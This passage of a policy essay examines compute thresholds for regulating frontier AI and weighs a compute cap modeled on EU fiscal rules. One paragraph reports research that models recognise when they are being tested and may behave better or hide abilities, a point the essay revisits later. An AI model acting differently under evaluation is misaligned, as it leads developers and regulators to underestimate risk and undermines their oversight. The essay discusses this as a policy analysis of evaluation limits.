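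### Reinforcement learning, distillation and compute at use

After the main training run, called pre-training, developers improve a model further. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added only about 1% to the total and developers repeat it so often that counting it would be a burden. They also noted that work done after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

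Their argument from size is weaker now. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented figures in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training. If a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on each, the model stays below the American threshold when only pre-training counts, but the full total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ crosses it. All three states count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the preamble to the EU's act also supports a broad count. Counting this compute is still a burden, but lawmakers were right to include it because it may be half of the total.

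Compute is harder to count when developers use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. In its report on R1, DeepSeek (2025) compared two ways of improving the same mid-sized model. The model scored 47% on a difficult American mathematics competition after reinforcement learning, and 73% after training on R1's answers, which takes far less compute. The small model benefits from the compute used to train the large one, but that compute may not be included in the small model's total.

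The first RAISE bill treated any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The version that passed covered only distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, and the 2026 amendment does not mention distillation. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate artificial training data, which includes the compute a large model uses to produce its answers but not the compute used to train it.

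A model can also become more capable after training if users let it work for longer or make more attempts. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in the same mathematics competition with one attempt at each. With no additional training compute, it solved 93% when it made 1,000 attempts at each problem and a scoring program chose among them.

If the cost of using a model falls 13-fold a year, a thousand attempts at a task will cost as much after 2.7 years as one did at the start. The thresholds in the EU's act and the state laws cover only training compute, so a model can gain abilities through repeated attempts without crossing them. Regulators could try to count the compute spent in use as well, but it depends on how much millions of customers use the model, and the developer can only estimate that before release. Compute would then lose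 one of its main advantages as a measure, which is that it can be known in advance.

### Should the threshold go up or down?

Better training methods seem to be a reason to lower the threshold, but European governments have mostly argued for raising it. MLex reported in August 2025 that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold. The Commission can change it without a new law. In February 2026 it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year and gave less priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold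 in the following months.

Part of the disagreement is about which models the threshold should cover. If the danger lies in particular abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon, the threshold should fall as those abilities take less compute to train. At the central rate Ho and colleagues found, it would have fallen about 12-fold since mid-2024. If the danger lies mainly in new models whose abilities nobody has seen, the threshold should follow the largest training runs. Their compute was growing about 4-fold a year in 2024, and at that pace the threshold would have risen about 28-fold over the same period.

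The AI Act's wording suggests that its compute threshold should rise as the largest models grow. It defines the relevant capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving target, which would require the Commission to keep updating the threshold. Raising it would let officials concentrate on fewer models, but it would also end scrutiny of older models even if they are as dangerous as before. That would be reasonable only if tests had shown those models to be safe or society had adapted to them.

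### How reliable are estimates of risk?

A regulator could avoid these problems by limiting estimated risk directly, but the estimates vary widely. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and experienced forecasters spent several months trying to persuade one another. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. Both estimates predate today's models. They differed by a factor of about eight even after the two groups had heard each other's arguments. A legal limit of 1% would have prohibited AI development if regulators had used the specialists' estimate, but not if they had used the superforecasters'.

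Estimates for a single AI model and a specific harm should be easier, but they face similar problems. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of accidents, while AI has caused few large disasters, so estimates have to rely on risk models and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues add that the information is split between companies, which know what their AI models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and weak points in society.

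Analysts can break a risk into steps. For a biological attack, they might ask separate experts about the idea, the materials, the production, the preparation and the release. This makes it harder for any one person to steer the result, but the errors multiply. If each of the five estimates is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the overall estimate is typically wrong by a factor of nearly five. If all five experts are too optimistic by a factor of two, the overall estimate is too low by a factor of 32.

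Testing a model's capabilities is easier than estimating its risk, but tests can miss a great deal. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability, but a model that fails may succeed later with better prompts, tools or extra training. Heim and Koessler therefore want testers to try such improvements before drawing conclusions.

Models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability, which would lead its developer to underestimate the risk.

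Tests can also overstate risk. A model may pass a test of biological knowledge even though a real attacker would still lack the materials or practical skill. A company that relies only on the test would hold back a useful model for little safety benefit.

### Who has an interest in a low estimate?

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit uncertainty in the estimates to produce the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". A strict limit set in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk is acceptable, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to underestimate the risk. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, likewise assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise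 and information. Officials have biases too, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster than for a useful product that never appeared.

California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company can therefore choose the most optimistic of several reasonable estimates. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, is meant to create checks inside the company. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign separate responsibilities for owning risks, supporting and monitoring risk management, overseeing it, and providing assurance. But the people with these responsibilities may all work for the same company.

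Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Under the engrossed text, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer also may not make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, who mainly checks whether it has followed the law and its own framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed every step of its framework even if the developer had greatly underestimated the risk.

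The Commission's power to evaluate models itself is the strongest check in any of these laws. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). With tens of models above the threshold, that may leave only one or two people to examine each.

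## Could an AI limit be built like the EU's spending path?

The AI laws of the EU and the three American states let a developer use as much compute as it can afford. Several proposals would change that, either by capping compute or by making developers wait before they use a new model in their research. A regulator could build such a limit with most of the parts of an EU spending path. The limit would be harder to run than a spending path, because better training methods keep changing what a given amount of compute can do, and a developer cannot undo a catastrophe the way a government can make up for overspending.

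### Who wants to limit inputs?

The strictest proposals are draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the compute at which the EU's extra duties begin. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could train another model on that scale. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce the ban, for decades if necessary.

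Other drafts allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. In the four that give figures, bans start at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP. The figures differ a thousandfold partly because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low one.

In the United States, the 2026 debate has mostly been about "pacing", which means slowing AI progress without necessarily stopping it. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the letter said that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of progress and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the signatories asked to prepare for a slowdown, not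 to begin one.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that a company use at most 15% of its compute to make AI more capable. The rest would go to uses such as serving customers and safety research. The company in their example starts out using 64% to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would lead to a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster.

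In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines legislation that mixes both kinds of limit. Developers would assess the risks of each new frontier model, outsiders would test it, and the government could block one that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. These rules would limit estimated risk. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait is an input limit, since a developer decides which models its researchers use.

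The wait would gain less time than one might expect, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model and finds that a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would delay superintelligence by 37 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

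Others object to slowing AI down, or to this way of doing it. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. An article by CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, questions whether the race can slow down, and quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown would need the agreement of leading developers in several countries. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would scare off investors and might end progress for a long time, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht is open to pacing but thinks companies could easily game a limit on inputs (*Putting Pacing Into Practice*, 2026).

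### The parts of a spending path

The table shows how a limit on AI could be modeled on the EU's system. The design is an illustration, not taken from any of these proposals, though several include parts of it.

| EU fiscal rules | Counterpart for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values of 60% for debt and 3% for deficits | A tolerable level of risk | Nobody can observe the risk |
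| Spending path | A compute path: yearly caps derived from the tolerable risk | Better training methods loosen the caps |
| Extra spending paid for by new taxes | Extra compute for verified safeguards | Nobody knows how much compute a safeguard is worth |
| Control account | An audited record of compute use | Saving compute later does not undo harm |
| Escape clause, capped at 1.5% of GDP | A capped and temporary exemption | Rivals will claim the same exemption |
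| New plan every four or five years | Fixed dates for revising the caps | Four years is too long |

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an anchor: a company must cause less than 1% existential risk a month, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A company that used the whole allowance every month would run a risk of about 11% over a year (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). Choosing the number is a political decision, as it was for the 60% debt value. Unlike a country's debt, however, the existential risk a company causes can't be measured.

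### A cap that has to fall every year

Inflation tightens an unchanged spending ceiling, but an unchanged compute cap gets looser, because developers learn to do more with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Researchers describe this in terms of effective compute, the amount a model would have needed with the methods of some base year:

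effective compute = training compute × efficiency of training methods

Suppose a regulator caps training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and efficiency triples every year.

| Year | Efficiency (2027 = 1) | Effective compute if the cap stays at 10²⁵ | Cap that holds effective compute at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2028 | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2029 | 9 | 9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
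| 2030 | 27 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 2031 | 81 | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²³ |

If efficiency triples each year, a fixed cap in FLOP would let effective compute triple too. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, and by 2031 a developer could use little more than 1% of the compute it could use in 2027. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues against a full pause and for limits such as caps that rise at an adjustable rate. But even if the regulator wanted AI to keep improving and let effective compute grow by half each year, the cap in FLOP would have to halve annually (1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5).

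The regulator would have to guess the efficiency gain in advance. The range that Ho and colleagues estimated runs from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. If the regulator assumes a tripling and is wrong, developers can use more or less effective compute than it intended:

| Actual efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after one year (intended = 1) | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
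| 1.8-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5.3-fold | 1.8 | 3.1 | 9.7 |

After four years, the length of an ordinary EU plan, the cap would be nearly eight times too strict or nearly ten times too loose. Errors about potential growth distort a spending path far less. Efficiency can also jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which a schedule written the year before would not have allowed for.

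Frequent revision would keep the error smaller. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes a draft by Miotti and Wasil in which the member states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. If they could measure the past year's efficiency gain and correct for it, the cap would be at most 1.8 times too loose before the next meeting, even with a gain at the top of the range. But companies plan data centres years ahead and, unlike a government with an EU spending path, would not know what they will be allowed to do with them.

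Developers also know the most about their own training methods, and have an interest in understating the gains, because a lower estimate means a higher cap. Lifland and colleagues would have officials measure what the models can do, for instance with an index of benchmark scores, and adjust the compute rules to the results. Officials would still judge a developer only on its compute, much as the EU judges a government in a deficit procedure on its spending.

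A falling cap also becomes harder to police. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. If efficiency keeps tripling, the limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and one after two to give the same protection, and after three years even one chip would be too many. They therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The EU has a milder version of this problem with tax breaks. Estimating what a new algorithm is worth would be much harder than estimating the cost of a tax break, particularly if the inventor keeps the algorithm secret.

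The cap might not need to fall so fast if it covered experiments as well as the final training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and assumes that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. The paper calls the assumption contestable because it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. If it is roughly right, a regulator should limit all the compute that a company uses to improve AI, as the EU limits a government's whole net expenditure and not only its largest project.

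Larsen and Dean's cap does cover experiments, but it is a share of a growing total. If a company's compute doubled every year, 15% of the new total would be more compute than the original 64% after just over two years. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests, among other options, a limit fixed at 10% of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026.

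An enforced wait avoids much of this recalculation, since a regulator can count 90 days without estimating efficiency. If progress speeds up, the same wait holds back more of it. Officials would still have to decide which models are "significantly" more capable than the last. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait's benefits last longer.

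### How much compute is a safeguard worth?

If revenue stays the same, another €1 billion of spending adds €1 billion to the deficit in any year. Compute has no such fixed relationship to risk. The economists who run the EU's debt analysis have to forecast growth and interest rates, but they know exactly how those figures combine to change the debt. An AI regulator would have to estimate the formula linking compute to risk as well as the numbers that go into it.

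This makes it hard to copy the rule that lets a government spend what a new tax raises. The AI version would let a developer use more compute if it added verified safeguards, such as filters that stop a model from helping to build weapons. Suppose a safeguard halves the risk. If risk is proportional to effective compute, the developer could use twice as much compute at the same risk. If risk only doubles with every tenfold increase in effective compute, the developer could use ten times as much. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, and both may be wrong if dangerous abilities appear suddenly.

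Safeguards can also stop working. When attackers find a way around a filter, the regulator can withdraw the credit, but the developer has already trained the larger model. It would be safer to count safeguards towards permission to release a model, but not towards permission to train a larger one. Theft would still be a risk, as Westover warns, because a thief can take a model or an algorithm that the developer never meant to release.

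### Overruns that a developer cannot repay

The control account is the easiest part to copy. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company logs every job that runs on its chips and sorts the jobs by whether they help to make AI more capable. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor verifies. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot define capability research precisely, so companies would be tempted to relabel it, just as finance ministries are tempted to relabel spending. Lifland and colleagues propose to deter this by making companies publish nearly all the code and results from compute set aside for safety, so that any capability research hidden there would help competitors.

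But the EU records overspending after it happens, when a government can still save in later years and bring its debt back to roughly where it would have been. A developer that has trained a dangerous model does not make it less dangerous by using less compute the next year. Deleting the model would help only if nobody had copied it and it had not yet done any harm. A regulator would therefore have to approve large training runs before they start, as Scher and colleagues propose. The account would be used to catch cheats, and it would not allow even small overruns, because developers could plan to use them.

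Credits for past restraint are doubtful for the same reason. The EU's credits for underspending make sense because the money a government saves reduces its debt. Suppose a developer uses half of its 10²⁵ FLOP in 2027 and carries the other half forward. The cap for 2028 is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so with the credit it could train a model on 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 times the cap. Having trained a smaller model in 2027 would not make the 2028 model any safer.

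AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training compute leads to a later jump in progress only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the limit and developers can then catch up to where they would otherwise have been. A right to save up compute would give them a legal way to catch up. Without that right, some developers may use their full allowance every year just to avoid losing it. That is wasteful, but the cap already allows for full use.

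### A cap that evidence can relax

Halac and Yared's combined rule sets two limits on the action, and the result matters only between them. Applied to AI, it would let a developer train freely below a lower cap. Between the lower cap and an upper one, the developer would need evidence of low risk that passed a test fixed in advance. Above the upper cap, the developer could not train, whatever the evidence. Some draft treaties have a similar band. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and *How to Catch a GPU* lists two proposals with licensing or monitoring between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP.

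Developers would benefit from knowing the test beforehand. In 2026 Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found it had similar capabilities, Fortune reported. Amodei wants such decisions to follow a defined procedure so they are not arbitrary or secret.

In Halac and Yared's model, however, the principal sees the result before deciding whether to impose a penalty. A regulator cannot wait to see whether an AI model causes a catastrophe, so the test has to use a forecast. The regulator therefore still needs the estimate of risk that the compute cap was supposed to make unnecessary.

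Westover doubts that such forecasts are good enough. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, and auditors would face heavy pressure to accept a weak argument. They might also favour some companies over others. Westover expects that companies would carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

This objection would defeat a rule that relied on the forecast alone, because a mistaken forecast could permit a model of any size. Two caps limit the damage. If the upper cap is ten times the lower one, a developer that passes the test when it shouldn't gets ten times as much effective compute, about the same gain as two years of better training methods would give it. A narrower gap between the caps makes the regulator less dependent on the test, but also gives developers less reason to gather the evidence.

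The combined rule also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the lower cap applies until the developer has shown that the risk is low. IFP, an American innovation policy think tank, instead proposes an "if-then" rule that gives companies incentives to move resources to other uses when automated AI research crosses a risk threshold. Under a rule like this, research continues at full speed as long as nobody finds a danger. But models can recognise tests and hide abilities, so a failure to find danger is weak evidence of safety. That favours the combined rule, although it would hold back some harmless models.

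Lifland and colleagues would start with simple limits on compute and add a ceiling on risk later. They consider the ceiling closest to the ideal, but harder to run competently and easier for a malicious government to abuse. Leicht would also use several kinds of limit in sequence. With two caps, a regulator could do this gradually. It could start with a narrow band and widen it if the forecasts proved accurate about smaller incidents, such as how often models break into systems they should leave alone.

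### An exemption for national security

A government that accepted a compute cap would probably want an exemption for its armed forces. In the EU, 19 of the 27 member states obtained the defence clause, and the EU soon extended it to energy projects, which suggests that such exemptions are popular and tend to spread. An AI exemption might start with weapons and expand to cyberdefence, then medicine.

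A military exemption from an AI cap would also do more damage than the EU's defence clause. Later governments can pay off the debt that the clause adds, but a single exempt training run could produce the very model that the cap was meant to prevent, and that model would be no safer for being military. One country's use of the exemption would also push others to use it. Portugal's extra defence spending does not threaten Spain, but if the United States trained a military model above the cap, China would have a strong reason to do the same.

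Verification would also become harder. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to suspect each other of hiding chips, so their treaty requires inspectors to know where the chips are and how they are used. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, goes further and makes all AI research public. Neither plan would allow secret military training runs.

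How much the United States needs an exemption depends on its lead over China. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the country has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A cap on the size of training runs would reduce that advantage, since both countries would face the same limit, but the United States could still run more experiments and more copies of its models.

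If governments insisted on an exemption anyway, it could state a maximum in FLOP, just as the Council wrote the 1.5% maximum into each country's permission under the defence clause. But the Council can extend that clause repeatedly, and the 2021 base year lets some countries use an allowance for increases they made before the clause existed. An AI exemption would need a final end date and would have to exclude earlier military projects. Military models should also have to pass the same safety test as civilian ones, with inspectors cleared to see them.
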